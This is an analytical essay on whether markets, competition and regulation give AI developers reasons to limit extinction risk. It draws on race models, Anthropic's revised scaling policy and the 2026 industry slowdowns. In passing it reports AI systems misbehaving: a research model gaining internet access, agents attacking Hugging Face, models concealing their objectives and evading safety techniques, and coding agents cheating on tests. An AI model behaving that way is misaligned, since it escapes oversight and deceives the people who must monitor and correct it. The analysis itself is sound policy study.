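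A shareholder has no reason to insure against extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who believed the warning could still buy the shares, because their value matters only if humanity survives.

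Elections can discourage governments from reducing the risk of extinction. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would cost about $850 per American each year. Voters would notice the tax before the next election, but they wouldn't know if it had prevented extinction. An AI boom can raise incomes before the election, while much of the danger may fall on a later government. Politicians do have some reason to be careful, since large majorities tell pollsters that they want safety standards even if AI develops more slowly.

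A planner who considers everyone's interests, including those of future people, has no election to win and no special share of the gains from AI. The planner might still accept more risk than the shareholder or the government if AI would prevent other disasters or greatly improve the whole future. But the planner would also be the most willing to wait, because a ten-year delay is a very small loss compared with everything that could follow.

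### When people disagree about the risk

Someone who thinks the risk is tiny sees no conflict between a developer's interests and humanity's. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, calls extinction by AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Growiec and Prettner list LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, lower than every cut-off above, including the 0.25% that came from counting later generations.

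Other people who run AI companies give much higher figures. Scribner reports that Elon Musk estimates about 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates 10% to 25%. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20% but adds that any such number is a wild guess.

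*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, put the risk at 0.38%, according to Growiec and Prettner. That is below most of the selfish cut-offs but too high for a planner whose limit is 0.25%.

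Some of these figures cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the researchers' question, but their answers add little independent evidence because models learn from human writing.

Small disagreements about each step toward extinction can also multiply into a large disagreement about the total risk. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into steps. AI that can do all human work has to arrive, take over important decisions, and either have the wrong goals from the start or fail to correct its goals later. Giving each of these four possibilities a 50% chance makes the total risk about 19%, roughly thirteen times the 1.4% that results from giving each a 20% chance.

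Knowledge of the subject may matter too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Learning about the dangers may have made the others more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have read more about them.

A company leader can give a high estimate of extinction risk and still build AI without being a hypocrite. In Jones's middle case, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth, which is far below an estimate of 20%, but it rises to 29% if AI also doubles life expectancy. A leader may also believe that rivals would build the same AI anyway, so stopping would remove only part of the risk.

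Differences in belief can be dangerous even if everyone is sincere and agrees on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose five companies would each accept a risk of extinction of up to 5%, and they estimate the risk from building a system at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Their average estimate is 6%, so together they would decide not to build it. If each company decides alone, the two most optimistic go ahead, and the other three face the same risk as if they had agreed to build it.

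## Does competition push developers to cut safety?

Competition pushes developers to cut safety if cutting it makes them faster and the rewards for finishing first are far greater than for finishing second. This can happen even when every company understands the danger and would rather go slowly. In February 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped a promise to pause development. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some of their own work, so competition evidently doesn't rule out all restraint.

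### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

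How much a team minds losing depends on its hostility to the others, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Capabilities range from 0 to 1, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If both teams choose a safety of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. Its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to fail, but this hurts the team only if it wins, which happens half the time. The expected loss is therefore 0.005, which is less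 than the gain, so the team is better off cutting safety.

The other team reasons in the same way, so both keep cutting. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At a safety of 0.5, a team would lose as much as it gained from a further cut, so neither wants to change. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had stayed completely safe, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5.

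With n teams, an enmity of e and capabilities between 0 and µ, each team chooses a safety of

µ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower safety because each is less likely to win, and so bears less of the risk it adds. A larger µ raises safety because skill then matters more to the result and skimping matters less.

### More teams, more hostility, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, or if all teams know each other's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities lie between 0 and 1.

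| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises when teams know their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and stronger teams, expecting this, cut safety too. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5.

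If all developers know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If enmity is 0.5, the runner-up is less keen to overtake, and the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the chance of disaster. If skill matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

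The percentages depend on invented scales, and real companies choose their level of safety many times, not once. Some experimental evidence does support the gambling by weaker teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. However, the experiment was a simple game without safety teams, regulators or reputations.

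### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. With enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff.

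Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it works, the firm that built it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it ends in catastrophe, both lose 100. The builder's average result is −20, so both firms would prefer that nobody built it. But if one firm quits, the other will build it anyway, and the firm that quit can expect −60. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, and the danger is the same either way, it can expect −40. Each firm therefore does better by staying in the race, even though both would be better off without one.

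More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they don't always make it more dangerous. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety too. The economists also find that a firm can benefit from committing to a slower, safer path, because its competitors slow down in response, provided they believe the commitment.

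Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm's restraint. In Gan's main illustration, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' own joint interest would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partially, and the risk falls by less than it would under the common rule.

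Slowing down also gains little time, because labs keep installing chips. If a lab cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 25%, it is delayed by only about four months.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the speed assumed in that scenario. The exercise shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but Gan did not measure how strong it actually is.

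### When rivals can watch each other

Firms that can respond to each other may hold back without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

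Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they kept level with each other and developed safely. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster of more than 2% a year, both firms do better by keeping level. They may still race, because each could gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

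A firm that can see what its rival is doing can hold back when the rival does, so information can support restraint here, whereas in the 2013 model knowing who is strong encourages risk-taking. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one can build a lead before the other reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), covers firms that can't restart once they have stopped. If each learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Finding out sooner generally helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. A firm also has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival would never stop.

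### When safety costs no speed

All these models depend on safety being slow or expensive. If a precaution doesn't slow a developer down, dropping it gains the developer no lead. Some precautions even save time, such as stopping a coding agent from cheating on its tests, because an agent that cheats is also bad at writing the company's software. An accident can also cause a longer delay than the precaution would have. In September 2026, for example, a containment failure at OpenAI halted its most important training for 11 days.

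*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that some firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Anthropic's experience suggests that protections become harder to provide as the danger rises. In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it announced its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this alone "at reasonable costs", but that it expected later protections to be much harder. According to the research organisation RAND, one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet and will probably require help from national security agencies. If the theory is right, companies will keep the easier protections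 and retreat from promises about the harder ones.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic did retreat from such a promise. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

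Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stronger measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's explanation was a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

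Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that can't make that case.

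The first promise resembles the leader's strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is to be as safe as its lead allows. That model predicts the most danger when the race is close, and the new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race.

The revision is fairly good evidence that competition weakens safety promises, but Anthropic had other reasons too. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had done less than the company had hoped. Blaming competitors is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. Still, a company without competitors could have kept the old promise and waited for better tests and stronger security, but Anthropic thought it couldn't wait.

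Parts of the new policy were a retreat, but Anthropic also added a duty to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. A voluntary policy is easy to change, though, and a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the months that followed. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

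Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but did not yet commit it to any particular delay.

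On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He described the delay as a first attempt to follow the principles he wanted in law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

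As an experiment, Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). More than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security and other safety work, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

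These steps may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, less than a tenth of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training starts.

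The 14-day wait does more, because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and its assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself are disputed. The mathematician Olle Häggström was still scathing about the offer, comparing it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

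### Does the race leave room for restraint?

On one view, the slowdowns show that competition doesn't force developers to go as fast as they can, and that developers who say they have no choice are exaggerating. Anthropic announced a six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, which it could hardly have done if every lost week had hurt it against rivals.

That conclusion goes too far. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own, and continuing could have led to a worse one. The pause shows that a company will stop for a visible danger, but not that it will risk falling behind competitors to guard against one that hasn't appeared. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and the 2013 model predicts that a leader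 will use some of its lead for safety. Restraint by a company that was behind would be stronger evidence against the theory.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Nobody has produced evidence for this, but the outside evaluators could check it against records of how the company used its chips. Better protection against theft is also worth paying for on commercial grounds alone, since a stolen model could end up with a competitor.

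The slowdowns may have been small for reasons other than competition. A company with no competitors might also take six weeks to improve its security and then carry on, if it thought that was enough. Amodei opposes stopping partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely.

Anthropic has done far less alone than Amodei says would be valuable. In September, he argued that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would add about a month by Lifland's estimate. At the World Economic Forum that January, an interviewer had asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Neither answer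 was a commitment, but both fit a race in which developers have room for weeks of restraint and a year looks too damaging to attempt alone.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a reason why even a sincere developer might not stop. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when the developer builds it quickly and 60% when a rival does, quitting doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. This reasoning depends on the developer being safer than its rivals, and every company can believe that it is the safest. If five companies all believe this, all five keep building, and at least four of them are wrong.

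### Slowing down together

In his September plan, Amodei therefore asks companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He called some of this coordination "legally challenging" and wrote that it "will require government support". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if each is willing to.

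The companies have not yet agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no such limit, so each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits might help indirectly, since evaluators inside each company could make progress harder to hide. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back more readily when they can see what their rivals are doing.

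Lifland welcomes the evaluators but thinks Amodei proposes far too little. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than the United States' lead over China allows. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, which the race models can't determine.

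A company that asks for common rules may be sincere and still be acting in its own interest. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But a rule that slows every company equally also tends to keep them in the same order, which benefits the company that is ahead when the rule takes effect.

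## Do customers, employees, investors and insurers reward safety?

Customers, investors and insurers mostly reward safety they can see and benefit from directly. This gives developers good reason to make AI reliable and secure, but little reason to spend money preventing a catastrophe. Employees come closest to an exception, because many of them understand the dangers and some have given up money to warn about them.

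### The race to the top

A developer that can't make its rivals slow down may still be able to make them more careful. Anthropic's founders built the company partly on this idea, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a race to the top. As he explained it in November 2026, a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can use, attracts talented people with its responsible practices, and shares its risk analyses so that society can supervise the industry better. In his account, competitors then match these practices.

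Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, in which companies lower their standards for fear of falling behind competitors, but he thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it.

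Market rewards can make the industry safer only if customers and employees can tell which developer is safer and care enough to change what they buy or where they work. Rivals also have to be able to copy the safer developer's practices, but not too quickly. Suppose a new practice costs $100 million and brings in an extra $150 million of profit a year until rivals copy it. The company makes a net gain only if copying takes longer than eight months. If rivals never copy it, the company keeps earning the extra profit, but the rest of the industry is no safer.

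Rivals copy some safety practices. Within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. But Anthropic has since dropped the most expensive part of its policy, the promise to pause. Amodei's evidence on recruitment is his own account. He doesn't name the practices, and a company can be "interested" in one without adopting it.

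He admits to a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. To keep its influence, Anthropic may therefore have to do more of what many safety researchers most want to limit.

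### What customers pay for

A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions wants the answers to be right and wants to keep criminals from extracting account details. It can partly check both by testing the AI on old questions and hiring people to attack it. Errors and leaks cost the bank money, so it has reason to pay for reliability and security.

The bank would also like to avoid a catastrophe, but it has little reason to pay to prevent one. Suppose a disaster would cost it $10 billion, and a developer's safety programme would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The programme is worth $10 million to the bank, which benefits even if it buys its AI from someone else. If the bank is one of 10,000 similar customers, and its contract makes the developer 0.01 percentage points more likely to fund the programme, choosing that developer is worth only $1,000 to the bank,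 so a rival with a slightly lower price would win the contract.

A developer's good record on catastrophic risk could still attract customers indirectly, because buyers who can't check everything may take it as a sign that the company is generally careful. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. That is consistent with businesses valuing safety, but they may have chosen Anthropic only for its coding tools.

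Later events suggest that quality matters more. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz blames the slow growth on models that were less useful in practice than rivals' models, and on problems with data retention, meaning how long the company keeps customers' data. This is one commentator's reading, but the complaints are about the product and customers' own data, and have little to do with catastrophe.

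The US government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its technology. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. A developer that protects people from surveillance by restricting its technology can therefore lose business even from customers who don't object to the restriction.

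### When safety research improves the product

Some safety research has earned far more money than it cost. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, said that its safety team so far was himself and Paul Christiano. That year the two, with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a way to train AI on people's choices between pairs of examples. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

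In 2022, OpenAI reported the results of training versions of its language model GPT-3 with human feedback. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts less often. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later that year. A model that does what people ask is easier to control and much easier to sell, so every major developer now has a commercial reason to pay for this kind of training.

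The market gives developers much less reason to fund research that customers don't notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of deception. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, warn that this is becoming harder. They want companies to agree not to develop models that nobody can monitor.

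Suppose a new design made a model 20% cheaper to run but made its reasoning unreadable. Customers would get the saving immediately. They would notice the loss of monitoring only if the model later deceived someone, and the victims might be other people. A developer that kept the readable design would have higher costs and no benefit that customers could see.

Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Customers can't tell a model that conceals its objectives well from one with no hidden objectives, so they have no reason to pay more for research that could distinguish the two.

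### Pressure from staff

Employees see much that customers can't, and developers compete hard to hire them. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a way to slow AI development, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 were from OpenAI.

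The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask their own employers to stop alone, which suggests that many of them also saw competition as the obstacle. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further, saying he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

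OpenAI announced its first pause less than three weeks after the letter. Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI escaping its makers' control. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made the same promise that month.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to staff pressure. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which was reason enough to change its procedures. Several signatories were senior leaders, so the letter may partly reflect decisions the companies were already considering.

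Employees who work closely with outsiders also take a risk. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal from OpenAI made former colleagues afraid to speak up, and they fear the company will use it as a pretext to limit outside evaluators. They deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. Their account is disputed and doesn't establish that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns. But even a justified dismissal can make others afraid to speak up if they don't know which rule the dismissed employees broke.

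Resigning draws public attention to a danger, but it can reduce the pressure for safety inside a company. Suppose 20 researchers in a team of 100 would refuse to work on a model they considered unsafe. If all 20 resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't refuse, the next unsafe project will meet less resistance. Employees' shares also make it expensive to leave or speak out. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

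Anthropic's recruitment argument depends on its reputation among safety researchers, which had weakened by the time its shares began trading in November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. If talented researchers agree with the coalition, Anthropic has a reason to win them back. It announced its training delay 11 days after the protest, although nobody has shown that the protest led to the delay.

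### What Anthropic told its investors

Safety is part of how Anthropic presents itself to investors. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company's legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the rest of the document. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed a model unilaterally, so that reading was slightly too pessimistic.

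Anthropic's IPO prospectus presents safety mostly as a possible source of losses. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so being candid can cost it money.

Chakravorti objects that Anthropic lists harms only as possible costs to itself. Its document mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. It covers the firm's share of the damage (L in the earlier example) and leaves out most of the damage to society (D), as one would expect from a document written for shareholders. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would describe the harm a company's products do to everyone else.

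Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for weaker safety promises. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. But its sales were growing so fast that investors could have cared about the promise and still paid more for the shares.

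In the best-known case, however, investors appeared to reward a safety decision. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next model, its shares rose about 7% as the market opened. But rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have moved the price. Investors may also have thought that such a short delay would cost almost nothing. A better test would compare each company's shares with those of its rivals after many safety announcements.

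Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That authority survived the slow third quarter, but Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could easily afford a six-week pause. A company that needed a new model to pay its bills would face a much harder choice.

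### Why insurers are holding back

Insurance could give developers a direct financial reason to be careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, while a careless one has a 3% chance. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge about $1 million and $3 million a year, plus its own costs. Being careful would then save about $2 million a year in premiums, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect both companies.

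Many insurers are avoiding AI risks. Their interest in excluding AI was already growing in July 2026 (Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, such exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property, and through policies for professional errors (Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Most insurers still did not mention AI in their policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, so a business may find out whether it is covered only after a loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions.

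One reason for the confusion is that AI can cause many kinds of loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists four described by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and a breakdown at a major AI supplier. Each involves different policies, but AXA XL and S-RM don't specify which policy would pay for which loss.

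Insurers also have little evidence for setting prices. Standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*. If that is right, insurers can't simply reuse their hacking checklists. The article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company aims to supply the missing evidence, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

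Insurance exclusions for AI can encourage care. A law firm without this cover must pay for AI mistakes itself, so it may choose a more reliable model or insist that the developer share the cost. But if the firm can't pay, its victims bear the loss. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries that the lack of cover will also discourage useful AI, and proposes government measures to help an insurance market develop.

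Even a better insurance market, or compulsory insurance, would leave the largest losses from an AI catastrophe uncovered. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Trout's limit of $20 billion in cover for one company would cover only 0.2% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster. Insurers can cover house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down at once, but a flaw in one AI model could affect thousands of insured businesses on the same day.

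### Are the warnings marketing?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that the most advanced AI was dangerous and called for regulation, while their companies were preparing to sell shares. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) discusses what they had to gain. Some critics think such warnings advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone would also seem capable of ordinary business tasks such as accounting. Others suspect the companies want rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

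Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that attention was moving away from existing risks, such as military AI that is already killing people. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the fear of doomsday hides a deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators who should protect the public.

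Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views long before they could profit from them. Amodei, for example, was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.

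The early record is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, and the survey shows that the companies didn't invent the fear. Alexander's claim that outsiders are just as concerned as company staff is less well supported, because his comparison relies mainly on well-known individuals. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at Google until 2023. Resigning may also have cost Coxon less than the millions Alexander suggests, since Bode says Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

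A sincere warning can still be useful to the company that gives it. According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to promote their safety work, although Coxon had called for a pause. Warnings about extinction can also draw press attention away from surveillance, even if nobody intends that. Alexander's reply is about what the companies' leaders believe, so it doesn't settle either point.

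Leaders' sincere concern about safety also does not determine what a company does. Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI developers to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. By Alexander's account, Brockman's side usually prevailed.

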